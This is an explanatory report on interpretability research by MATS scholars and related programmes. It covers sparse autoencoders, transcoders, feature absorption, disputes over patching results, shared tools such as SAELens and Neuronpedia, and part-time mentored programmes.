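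In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had invented distributed alignment search, objected to calling these results illusions. They argued that the definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive, desirable explanations, and that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions.

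The disagreement is partly about what counts as the true explanation. The layer might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, in which case patching one of them would reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues admitted that they had no definition of the true explanation, but considered such cancellation unlikely. They found equally effective directions after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is a strong argument against cancellation, because a random layer has not learned anything about names.

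Later researchers have taken the warning seriously, but they have not settled the argument. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the earlier paper's advice to patch the residual stream. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes the dispute over how common the problem is and tests ways of detecting harmful cases.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explained more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. They proved that if researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up to approximately the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer in the opposite direction. Training that rewards a larger effect selects such parts, and most of the excess disappeared when they changed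 only the training objective.

The sentiment paper's score of 109.8% is therefore no better as evidence than a lower score would be. The case for the direction does not depend on that score, since the average-difference method scored 73.9% without training on the model's answers. The trained residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues presented as a success also had a larger effect than the whole activation. They had further evidence for that direction, because they separately checked that the name movers read from it.

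### Recognising names and making up answers

Scholars in a later cohort studied why a chat model sometimes invents facts about a person or film it has no information about, and sometimes declines to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained. They presented their paper, *Do I Know This Entity?*, at the ICLR conference in 2025.

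They asked a model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each autoencoder feature by the difference in how often it was active on the two groups, so a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They chose the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, to avoid one that worked for only one category, such as basketball players.

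The feature they chose for unknown names was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. When they added its direction to the activations of the smaller chat model, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the direction for known names only slightly reduced how often it declined, though in one example the model then made up details about Wilson Brown. The autoencoders were trained on Gemma before its chat training, so the researchers concluded that chat training had probably reused something the model had already learned.

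The unknown-name direction also made the attention heads that retrieve facts attend less to the name. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

To get these effects, the researchers added a vector about twice the size of a typical activation. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that the unknown-name feature can make the model decline. But when they set the feature to values that occur on ordinary questions, the model's behaviour hardly changed. They also copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a similar question about a known one, which reproduced only a small fraction of the usual difference in how often the model declines. The tests did detect effects for a control direction.

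The feature is therefore good evidence that the model distinguishes names it can recall facts about from names it cannot, but weak evidence that the model normally uses this feature to decide whether to answer. Other researchers have still found it useful, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of feature in a method for making models forget information.

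Oscar Obeso had also worked with Andy Arditi and others on a 2024 paper that found refusal in chat models depends largely on one internal direction. The result prompted follow-up work at several laboratories.

### Who did what

Contribution statements show how mentors and scholars divided the work on the maze, sentiment and patching papers.

| Paper | Mentor | Scholars and other co-authors |
|---|---|---|
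| Mini and colleagues | Turner proposed the project, suggested the cheese vector and the redirection experiments, and wrote some of the code | Mini built the maze tools, Peli Grietzer analysed the network's behaviour and helped find the channel used to redirect it, and Mrinank Sharma wrote most of the paper |
| Tigges and colleagues | Nanda suggested the initial project and analysed individual neurons | Oskar Hollinsworth studied the sentiment direction, and Tigges studied the circuits and discovered summarisation |
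| Makelov and colleagues | Nanda had the original idea and devised the tiny network | Aleksandar Makelov made the connection to editing facts and wrote most of the paper, and Georg Lange ran most of the experiments on two-name sentences |

The mentors proposed the questions, and the scholars and their co-authors did most of the experiments. But Tigges and Makelov also made discoveries beyond the ideas they were given, which is better evidence of research ability than completing a planned experiment. Turner seems to have been more involved in the daily work than Nanda, at least on these papers.

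Nina Panickssery also seems to have done more on the Llama 2 paper than carry out a mentor's plan. The paper draws on two posts she had published alone in 2023, one about using steering to find flaws in models and the other about sycophancy datasets.

People who were not MATS scholars also contributed to these papers. Only two of the maze paper's six authors, Mini and Grietzer, had MATS support. Atticus Geiger, who co-invented distributed alignment search, was a second adviser on the sentiment paper and suggested testing the direction on real reviews. He also gave Makelov and Lange feedback and helped write parts of their paper, then co-wrote the reply that disputed it.

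Obeso then led a larger project, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which he and Javier Ferrando worked on as part of MATS. Obeso built the datasets, designed the main experimental framework and ran most of the experiments. Arditi led the writing, and Nanda helped fund the project.

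## What did scholars contribute to sparse autoencoders and shared software?

Ferrando and colleagues could use ready-made sparse autoencoders in 2024, but at the start of 2023 the method worked well only on simulated data and poorly on real language models. MATS scholars helped get it working on real models, and later found some of its most serious faults.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a language model over a large amount of text and save its activations at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few features. In the version from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values c, and a decoder turns c back into an approximate activation x̂:

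c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is one feature's direction. The encoder measures how far x lies along each direction, then adds a learned number from b, which is almost always negative and so acts as a threshold. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, so a feature below its threshold is off. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results.

Training adjusts M and b to reduce this loss:

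loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the values in c)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. Researchers choose α, which sets how much accuracy they will give up for a shorter description.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one that grows with legal language and one that grows with French, and a French contract produces (3, 4). An autoencoder with no thresholds and two features, one pointing along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), gives the features values of 3 and 4 and rebuilds the activation exactly.

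A larger autoencoder could also have a feature for French legal text, pointing along (0.6, 0.8), with a threshold of 0.5. Its value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 4.5. If the thresholds of the two general features are now 4, both are off, and the decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). With α = 0.2, the losses are:

| | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two general features | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
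| One specialised feature | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9 | 1.15 |

The specialised feature has the lower loss on this text even though it is less accurate. This is a problem for anyone studying how the model works, because the penalty favours a short description whether or not the model treats French legal text as a single thing.

### From a replication to a paper

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had tried sparse autoencoders at Conjecture in 2022. In *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, they created artificial activations from features they had chosen, and found that a simple autoencoder could recover those features.

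In the months before the summer 2023 MATS cohort, newcomers began to build on this. Robert Huben wrote an explainer with small worked examples, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so a group rewrote it, and Sharkey answered their questions. They released their version in *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. They planned to spend the lead-up to MATS trying larger models and testing whether the features were easier to interpret than neurons.

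They needed a way to measure this for many features. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a post from the summer cohort, describes how they adapted a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages where a feature is strongly active and writes a short explanation of it. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on each word of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. For example, GPT-4 explained one feature as the dollar sign in financial data, and that explanation scored 0.38. The feature was also active on "£" and "€", so a broader explanation would probably have scored higher.

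In the finished paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 features from their autoencoders with 150 directions from each of several other methods, including random directions and two standard statistical techniques. Their features scored much higher in the early layers of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last one. Scores also varied between individual features, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one layer, so some of GPT-4's explanations were useless.

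On the indirect object task, the researchers could also change the model's answer by patching fewer features than they needed with a standard technique. But the autoencoder lost a lot of information. Replacing the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so the model became much less certain of the next word.

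MATS's *Summer 2023* page lists only Hoagy Cunningham as a fellow on this paper, and the acknowledgements credit the programme with helping only him. Two co-authors had grants from other funders. Sharkey, the last author and already a MATS mentor, had moved to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he co-founded. A loose group around Sharkey's earlier project therefore produced the paper, and MATS supported one of the group's lead members.

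Cunningham and colleagues posted the paper in September 2023. On 4 October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which used the same basic method and described the earlier work as independent. But the two groups knew of each other. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had commented on a draft of Sharkey's 2022 report and replicated its results. Anthropic was already working on something very similar when the report came out.

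Anthropic studied a smaller model in much more depth. It trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer, and the largest had 131,072 features for 512 neurons. Cunningham and colleagues used at most 50 million activations, and training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The method would very likely have appeared that autumn without them, but they showed that a few people with little computing power could get it to work on real language models, which mattered for the scholars who came next.

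MATS counts over 1,000 citations for the paper, but papers on the subject often cite it together with Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. A researcher who reviewed Anthropic's paper on LessWrong thought it was a substantial part of why the method had become so influential.

### What attention layers write

Anthropic had trained its autoencoders on neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues had mainly used the residual stream. Nanda suggested training them on the combined output of the attention heads in a layer. Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski did most of the work, partly with MATS support. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), they inspected 30 random features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and judged an average of 80% of them interpretable. They also measured how well the model predicted text when the autoencoder's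 reconstruction replaced a layer's attention output. On a scale where 0% means replacing that output with zeros and 100% means leaving it alone, the layers scored between 76% and 99%.

Judging whether a feature is interpretable is subjective, so the paper's findings about particular circuits are better evidence that the method works. One of them fills a gap in the indirect object study by Wang and colleagues, who found that the model uses a signal about the position of the repeated name but could not tell what kind of position it was.

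Kissane and colleagues deleted the features in one layer one at a time and found three that clearly mattered. All three were active on repeated names, depending on whether the name had first appeared before or after the word "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John first appears after "and". The researchers guessed that the signal consisted only of the name's position relative to "and".

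The guess came from the autoencoder, but they tested it without using the autoencoder, so the evidence does not depend on whether the features are real. They replaced the names and added filler text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept the order around "and". When they patched in activations from these very different sentences, 93% of the model's preference for the right name remained. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", just 43% remained.

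They used features in a similar way to explain why GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in the same layer. Head 5.1 mostly continues a pattern when at least two words in a row match the earlier text, while head 5.5 often does so after only one match. When the researchers changed the second-to-last matching word, head 5.1's average attention to the word that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

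Krzyzanowski also examined the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. Only 14 heads seemed to have a single role. A circuit diagram that shows each head with one role may therefore be accurate for one kind of sentence but omit most of what the heads do in others.

### Following a computation through a layer

Most of a transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers. Scholars had often left MLP layers out of their circuits because they are hard to trace. Autoencoders could describe the activations before and after an MLP layer, but each feature is usually a mixture of very many neurons. A researcher could use patching to show that a feature for Polish surnames switches on some later feature in one sentence, but not whether it always does so or whether English surnames have the same effect.

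Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder. It has an encoder and a decoder, like an autoencoder, but researchers train it to produce the layer's output from the layer's input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

MLP(x) is the real layer's output, TC(x) is the transcoder's, and λ has the same role as α. Other researchers had proposed the idea but had not explored it.

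The advantage is that the link between an earlier feature and a later one becomes a simple product:

contribution = (value of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The second part depends only on the transcoders' learned numbers, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.5, an earlier feature with a value of 4 adds 2 to the later one, and the same feature with a value of 1 adds 0.5. (This covers the direct route between the two features. Attention heads can also carry information between them, and the researchers calculated that separately.)

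The same kind of calculation shows which words would activate a feature, without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring word parts included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond mainly to Polish and other eastern European surnames.

To check whether transcoder features were as easy to interpret as autoencoder features, the researchers mixed 50 of each from a 410-million-parameter model and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. The difference is too small to show that transcoder features are easier to interpret, but they did not seem to be harder. Transcoders also did at least as well as autoencoders on measures of sparsity and accuracy in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

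Dunefsky and colleagues do not explicitly link their paper to MATS, but they thank AI Safety Support, which also funded MATS, so the programme probably supported the work.

Anthropic used a more elaborate kind of transcoder in its 2025 research on circuit tracing, which follows features through a model from a prompt to its answer. This is good evidence that the approach was useful beyond Nanda's stream. However, a transcoder only approximates the real layer and may reach the same output by different steps.

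### Why autoencoders of different sizes disagree

The two autoencoders in the French contract example break the same activation into different features. If real autoencoders do this too, neither set of features can be the definitive list of concepts a model uses.

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). The MATS page for Summer 2024 lists Leask, Bussmann and their co-author Michael Pearce as fellows on related papers.

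Researchers inserted features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. Others mostly duplicated features it already had. The researchers also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that many features could be split into parts. A feature for Einstein, for instance, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A small autoencoder therefore leaves out concepts and a large one includes combinations, so researchers cannot avoid both problems by picking the right size.

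Bussmann and Nanda tried to fix this with Noa Nabeshima and Adam Karvonen, another MATS fellow from summer 2024. They presented *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The method arranges features in nested groups, like matryoshka dolls, and each group has to rebuild the activation on its own. The smallest group contains the first few thousand features, and the largest contains all of them. In the earlier example, the legal and French features would have to work without the specialised one, so training could not switch them off whenever the specialised feature was available.

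In Gemma 2, the nested autoencoders isolated single concepts better than standard ones and had less feature absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. They rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately. They are an improvement for someone who wants to find or remove a particular concept, but researchers still choose the sizes of the groups, so the results do not show that the model itself uses any particular level of detail.

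To measure such gains, researchers needed more than reconstruction and sparsity scores. Karvonen and Can Rager, also a fellow, developed a test in which the researcher trains a classifier that relies partly on a misleading clue. A language model then identifies features unrelated to the task, and the researcher deletes them. If the autoencoder is good, the classifier should stop relying on the clue but keep the information it needs. Karvonen later helped lead SAEBench, a set of tests with more than ten contributors. SAEBench showed that better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

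### SAELens, Neuronpedia and Decode Research

Much of this research relied on shared software. Joseph Bloom, a scholar in Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24, had taken over maintenance of TransformerLens, the library Nanda started. Bloom also wrote SAELens, a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders, and in 2024 released trained autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Newcomers could then start by studying features instead of spending the first weeks of a fellowship learning to train a working autoencoder.

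Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up a feature and see the passages that activate it most, along with the words it makes more or less likely. Johnny Lin built it and later founded Decode Research with Bloom to develop Neuronpedia and related tools. MATS mentions Decode Research among the achievements of its summer 2024 cohort.

Other researchers' work is better evidence of how the tools were used than download counts would be. Dunefsky and colleagues used SAELens in their transcoder research. Kissane and colleagues thanked Lin for adding their autoencoders to Neuronpedia, which helped them quickly interpret the features behind the "and" finding. Both papers came from people close to Nanda and Bloom, so they are weak evidence of the tools' wider reach. In 2025, Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools with an interactive version on Neuronpedia. This is stronger evidence, because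 a company that large could have built its own site.

Later scholars have kept adding to SAELens. One from a more recent MATS cohort also left Claude, Anthropic's AI model, working overnight on a new autoencoder design. By morning, the autoencoder's score for recovering known features from artificial data had risen from 0.88 to 0.95 out of 1. A scholar in 2023 might have spent much of a summer on this kind of improvement.

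### Results on practical tasks

High scores from automatic explanations proved to be weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that the usual measures were broadly similar for trained models and models with random weights. A random model has learned no concepts, so an autoencoder can produce features that look interpretable by picking up patterns in the text.

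A more demanding test is whether autoencoders outperform simpler methods at a useful task. Kantamneni, Joshua Engels (a MATS fellow) and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder features as inputs to simple classifiers, or probes. They chose conditions where a list of meaningful features ought to help, such as having few examples or some wrong labels. The features sometimes helped on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

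Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages absent from the training data. Probes on ordinary activations did this better than probes on autoencoder features, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These results are strong evidence against using an autoencoder to detect a concept when researchers already know what it is and have labelled examples. They can train a probe on those examples instead. Autoencoders are more likely to help when nobody knows what to look for, as with the three features that led Kissane and colleagues to the word "and".

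There are exceptions even for detection. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in October 2025 that it had deployed probes on autoencoder features at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to find personal information in text. Goodfire has a commercial interest in presenting this as a success, but at least one company found the method worth using. Academic researchers have also kept working on sparse autoencoders. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), cites studies that apply them to document search, training data selection and the study of how models represent different languages. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to improve how they are trained.

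### Are neurons really so tangled?

The original argument for sparse autoencoders was that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) weakened this argument in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further that October, estimating in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata thinks many neurons look tangled only because they have grown outwards from one idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does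 not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on where one draws the line between one job and two.

The following month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Jasmine Shone did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two unrelated questions, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely.

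This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron that adds one concept at a time could still add different ones on different occasions. Both findings are about MLP neurons, but researchers have trained many autoencoders on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found that the individual numbers in the residual stream were no easier to interpret than random directions. So even if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers still need some way to describe the residual stream.

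Clear neurons may also be too numerous for a short explanation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided technical support for Cammarata's essay. Tigges, the lead author, is the former scholar who discovered summarisation in the sentiment study. In the parts of one model that it selects for each word, the team kept only the most active neurons, about 8% of the total, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in error within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons per word.

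Neurons have a practical advantage because using them doesn't require training an extra network. In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same kind of method that had beaten autoencoders the year before.

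Sharkey, now at Goodfire, has moved on from the autoencoders he helped introduce. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page, he wants projects in his stream to draw on newer ideas such as parameter decomposition, which breaks a network's learned weights, rather than its activations, into parts.

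## What did part-time, remote and smaller mentored programmes add?

MATS scholars work full-time, and most move to Berkeley for the research phase. AI Safety Camp and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) offer mentored research online for people who fit it around a job or a degree. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) is closer to MATS because it is full-time and in person, but its participants work in small teams that each write one paper with a supervisor.

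| | AI Safety Camp | SPAR | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | At least 5 (2024) | 5–20 | Full-time |
| Length | About 3½ months | 3 months | 13 weeks |
| Location | Online | Online | London |
| Pay | Up to $1,500 in total for project leads, and sometimes a stipend for members (2025) | None (early 2025) | £11,000 |
| Team size | About 4 | Mentor decides; about 3 in 2023 | 3–4 |
| Typical mentor | Someone with a project idea and some research experience | Someone with the experience of a late PhD student or MATS scholar | An experienced researcher |
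| Admission rate | – | 40% in spring 2023; 13–33% in autumn 2025, depending on how many projects people applied to | – |

### How a part-time project works

At AI Safety Camp, applicants propose research projects that they want to lead. The organisers check each plan and whether the applicant has the skills and time to carry it out. They turn down projects they think would advance AI capabilities more than safety. Newcomers then apply to the accepted projects, and each research lead picks a team and guides its work. In 2024, teams met weekly from mid-January to late April, did the rest of the work in their own time and presented their results at the end.

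SPAR works in much the same way. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS) started it in spring 2023 with 12 mentors and 38 participants. According to BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023), the projects included separating overlapping features in neural networks and detecting backdoors hidden in small models. Groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford later helped run the programme.

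BASIS thought MATS set a very high bar for mentors, and that graduate students and some MATS scholars could supervise undergraduates well. It listed 11 projects for that first round, four of which had a supervisor affiliated with MATS. SPAR therefore added to the scarce supply of supervision by using people who were still fairly new to research. These supervisors practised leading a project, while their teams started with a question that someone had already formulated.

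### Who could take part

People who can't join a full-time, in-person programme may still have ten hours a week for research, such as a software engineer who can't leave a job for ten weeks, a student in the middle of term, or someone who can't move to California or London. In its 2026 fundraiser, AI Safety Camp said its remote format brought in people from fields such as law and hardware design, and from places such as India. Nanda's MATS training phase is also remote and mostly part-time, but anyone who gets through it has to be free for the full-time programme.

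Unpaid work also excludes people. AI Safety Camp's organisers wanted to pay $1,000 to each team member who needed it in 2026, so that young researchers would not have to take side jobs. A part-time programme without stipends suits people with a salary or family support better than students who work evenings to pay rent.

SPAR does not require research experience and says many of its participants have had none. But most projects in its first round asked for strong experience in deep learning or reinforcement learning, and most successful applicants had good research experience in machine learning. Mentors also saw the Berkeley applications first, and took 17 of 34 Berkeley applicants compared with 21 of 62 from elsewhere.

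By autumn 2025, competition for some mentors was intense. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting into any of them, and those who applied to six or more had a 33% chance. People who applied to more projects may have been more committed, so applying more widely may not explain the whole difference.

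### What five or ten hours a week allows

An AI Safety Camp team member working the minimum of five hours a week in 2024 would have worked about 75 hours. SPAR's range of 5 to 20 hours a week comes to 65 to 260 hours over 13 weeks. A MATS scholar working 40 hours a week for ten weeks puts in 400 hours, and a LASR participant puts in 520. A camp team of four working the minimum would therefore put in about 300 hours combined, fewer than one MATS scholar, and some of those hours would go on meetings and on recalling the previous week's work.

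Mentors could also be much less involved. For its early rounds, SPAR's *For Mentors* asked for at least one hour a week per project and let mentors leave students to manage themselves. The median MATS scholar, by comparison, reported two hours of communication a week with a mentor. SPAR later listed 2 to 10 hours a week for mentors, but a team still has to share that time.

BASIS's organisers spent little time overseeing projects during the first semester, and later regretted being less able to notice when one was going off track. MATS pays research managers to provide this oversight. BASIS had no funding and couldn't immediately reimburse participants for the computing power they used.

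It is hard to tell how many people drop out. BASIS reported how many participants mentors accepted, but not how many finished. It listed three public write-ups from about a dozen projects and said the list was incomplete. AI Safety Camp's organisers described stipends as "a commitment device", which suggests that keeping people involved takes effort. TARA, a part-time AI safety course in Australia, used a deposit instead. According to *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, participants paid 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 if they attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and finished a project.

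Teams also have to decide whether to continue after the programme ends. AI Safety Camp advises people not to promise anything beyond the official end date, but encourages teams that work well together to keep going. The Mentorship for Alignment Research Students programme (MARS) in Cambridge paid for computing power and in-person research sprints for some of the team behind *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Such sprints are a cheap way to get some of the benefits of a residential programme, although this team also had funding from the Alignment Research Center.

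*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an outside assessment based on interviews with participants and mentors, questioned whether even teams that finish produce more than their members would have separately, since mentoring takes up a researcher's time. The case for these programmes therefore depends largely on what newcomers learn and whether they go on to do more research.

### Why a feature for "S" can miss the word "short"

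In 2024, a LASR Labs team found a serious fault in sparse autoencoders. Joseph Bloom, a former scholar of Nanda's, was the senior author, and the team used Neuronpedia and Bloom's SAELens library.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seem to detect words beginning with a particular letter. They found that such a feature can stay off for a few of those words when a more specific feature activates instead, and they coined the term "feature absorption" for this.

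Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short". The word "sun" produces (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1) because it also starts with S. An autoencoder can represent "short" in either of these ways:

| | Active features | Reconstruction | Sum of feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "Starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
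| Absorption | "Short" at 1.41, pointing along (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact, but training penalises the sum of the feature values, so it favours absorption. The encoder can switch off the "starts with S" feature for "short" by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short", so the feature now means "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'". This requires separate encoder and decoder directions, which the autoencoder described earlier did not have.

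The team first tested this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, the autoencoder absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one, which did not affect the other two.

The researchers then studied Gemma 2 2B and autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on it. Spelling made a good test because the right answer is known for every word. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a probe for each letter and looked for the autoencoder feature closest to it. No autoencoder did as well as the probes.

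In one autoencoder, feature 6510 was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" in its various spellings, was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of information about the letter.

To check that the model was using this information, the researchers did two experiments:

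1. They set feature 1085 to zero and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the average score for the other letters. This had a far larger effect than removing any other feature.
2. They took out the part of feature 1085 that pointed along the probe's direction, then removed what was left. This had no significant effect.

The second experiment matters because feature 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short". The result shows that the model depended on the feature's spelling information.

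The team measured how common absorption is by looking for words that the probe classified correctly but the usual letter features missed. They counted a case only if one other feature pointed partly along the probe's direction and had a much larger effect than the rest. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and a smaller number for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that used fewer features at a time, so changing these settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

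The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several features. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it outputs its answer. The researchers chose their cut-offs by inspecting examples, so the exact rates matter less than the fact that absorption kept appearing.

Someone trying to detect deception, for instance, could find a feature that looks right in every example they check but misses other cases for no obvious reason. Absorption may be part of why simple probes later did better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful intent.

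### Two projects that began at AI Safety Camp

Most interpretability methods require running a model on a lot of text. A project that started at AI Safety Camp tried instead to read what a layer computes directly from its weights. The first paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), came out in June and acknowledged the camp. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues extended the work that October in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), by which time MATS was supporting two of them. Sharkey suggested the idea and co-authored the second paper.

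An ordinary MLP layer applies a function such as ReLU to each of its internal numbers, which makes it hard to work out from the weights how inputs combine. A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums instead. Its output is then a sum of products of inputs, and standard linear algebra can break it into a few squared terms. For a layer that multiplies two inputs, a and b, the result is

a × b = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

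If a is 1 and b is 0, both terms are ¼, so they cancel. If both inputs are 1, the terms are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. The layer responds only when both inputs are present.

Pearce and colleagues found something close to this in a small model trained on simple stories. In a sad story, the model favours words like "bad", but after "not" it has to switch to a word like "good", as in "it was not good". One feature makes this switch when it receives signals for both negative words and "not". Its weights had one large positive term and one large negative term, as in the formula. These two terms alone predicted the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66.

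The researchers said they had hand-picked this example. In a broader check on three language models, two terms alone gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only the text on which each feature was active. They also used the method on models that recognise handwritten digits. They saw from the weights that one model had overfitted to pixels at the edge of the image, and used this to design a pattern that made it misread digits.

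The method does not work on the MLP layers in most current language models because those layers aren't bilinear. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers perform as well or nearly as well, so a developer could choose to use them. But to find meaningful features in the language models, the researchers still needed sparse autoencoders, which they had to train on text.

An earlier camp project produced *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 12 authors, many of whom had met through the programme. The team trained small transformers on mazes written as lists of connected squares. Using a separate probe for each possible wall, they could reconstruct most of a maze from their best model's activations at a single position, just before it began to write its path. The probes' average accuracy was over 90%, although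 the outer walls were easy because they are always there. The team also found attention heads that attended mainly to squares one step away through the maze.

These results showed that the model had information about the maze, but not that it used that information. A follow-up, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), used sparse autoencoders to look for causal evidence that it did. The follow-up also used a software library that members of the camp team had built for generating mazes. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), a study of larger language models, discusses this line of work and the library.

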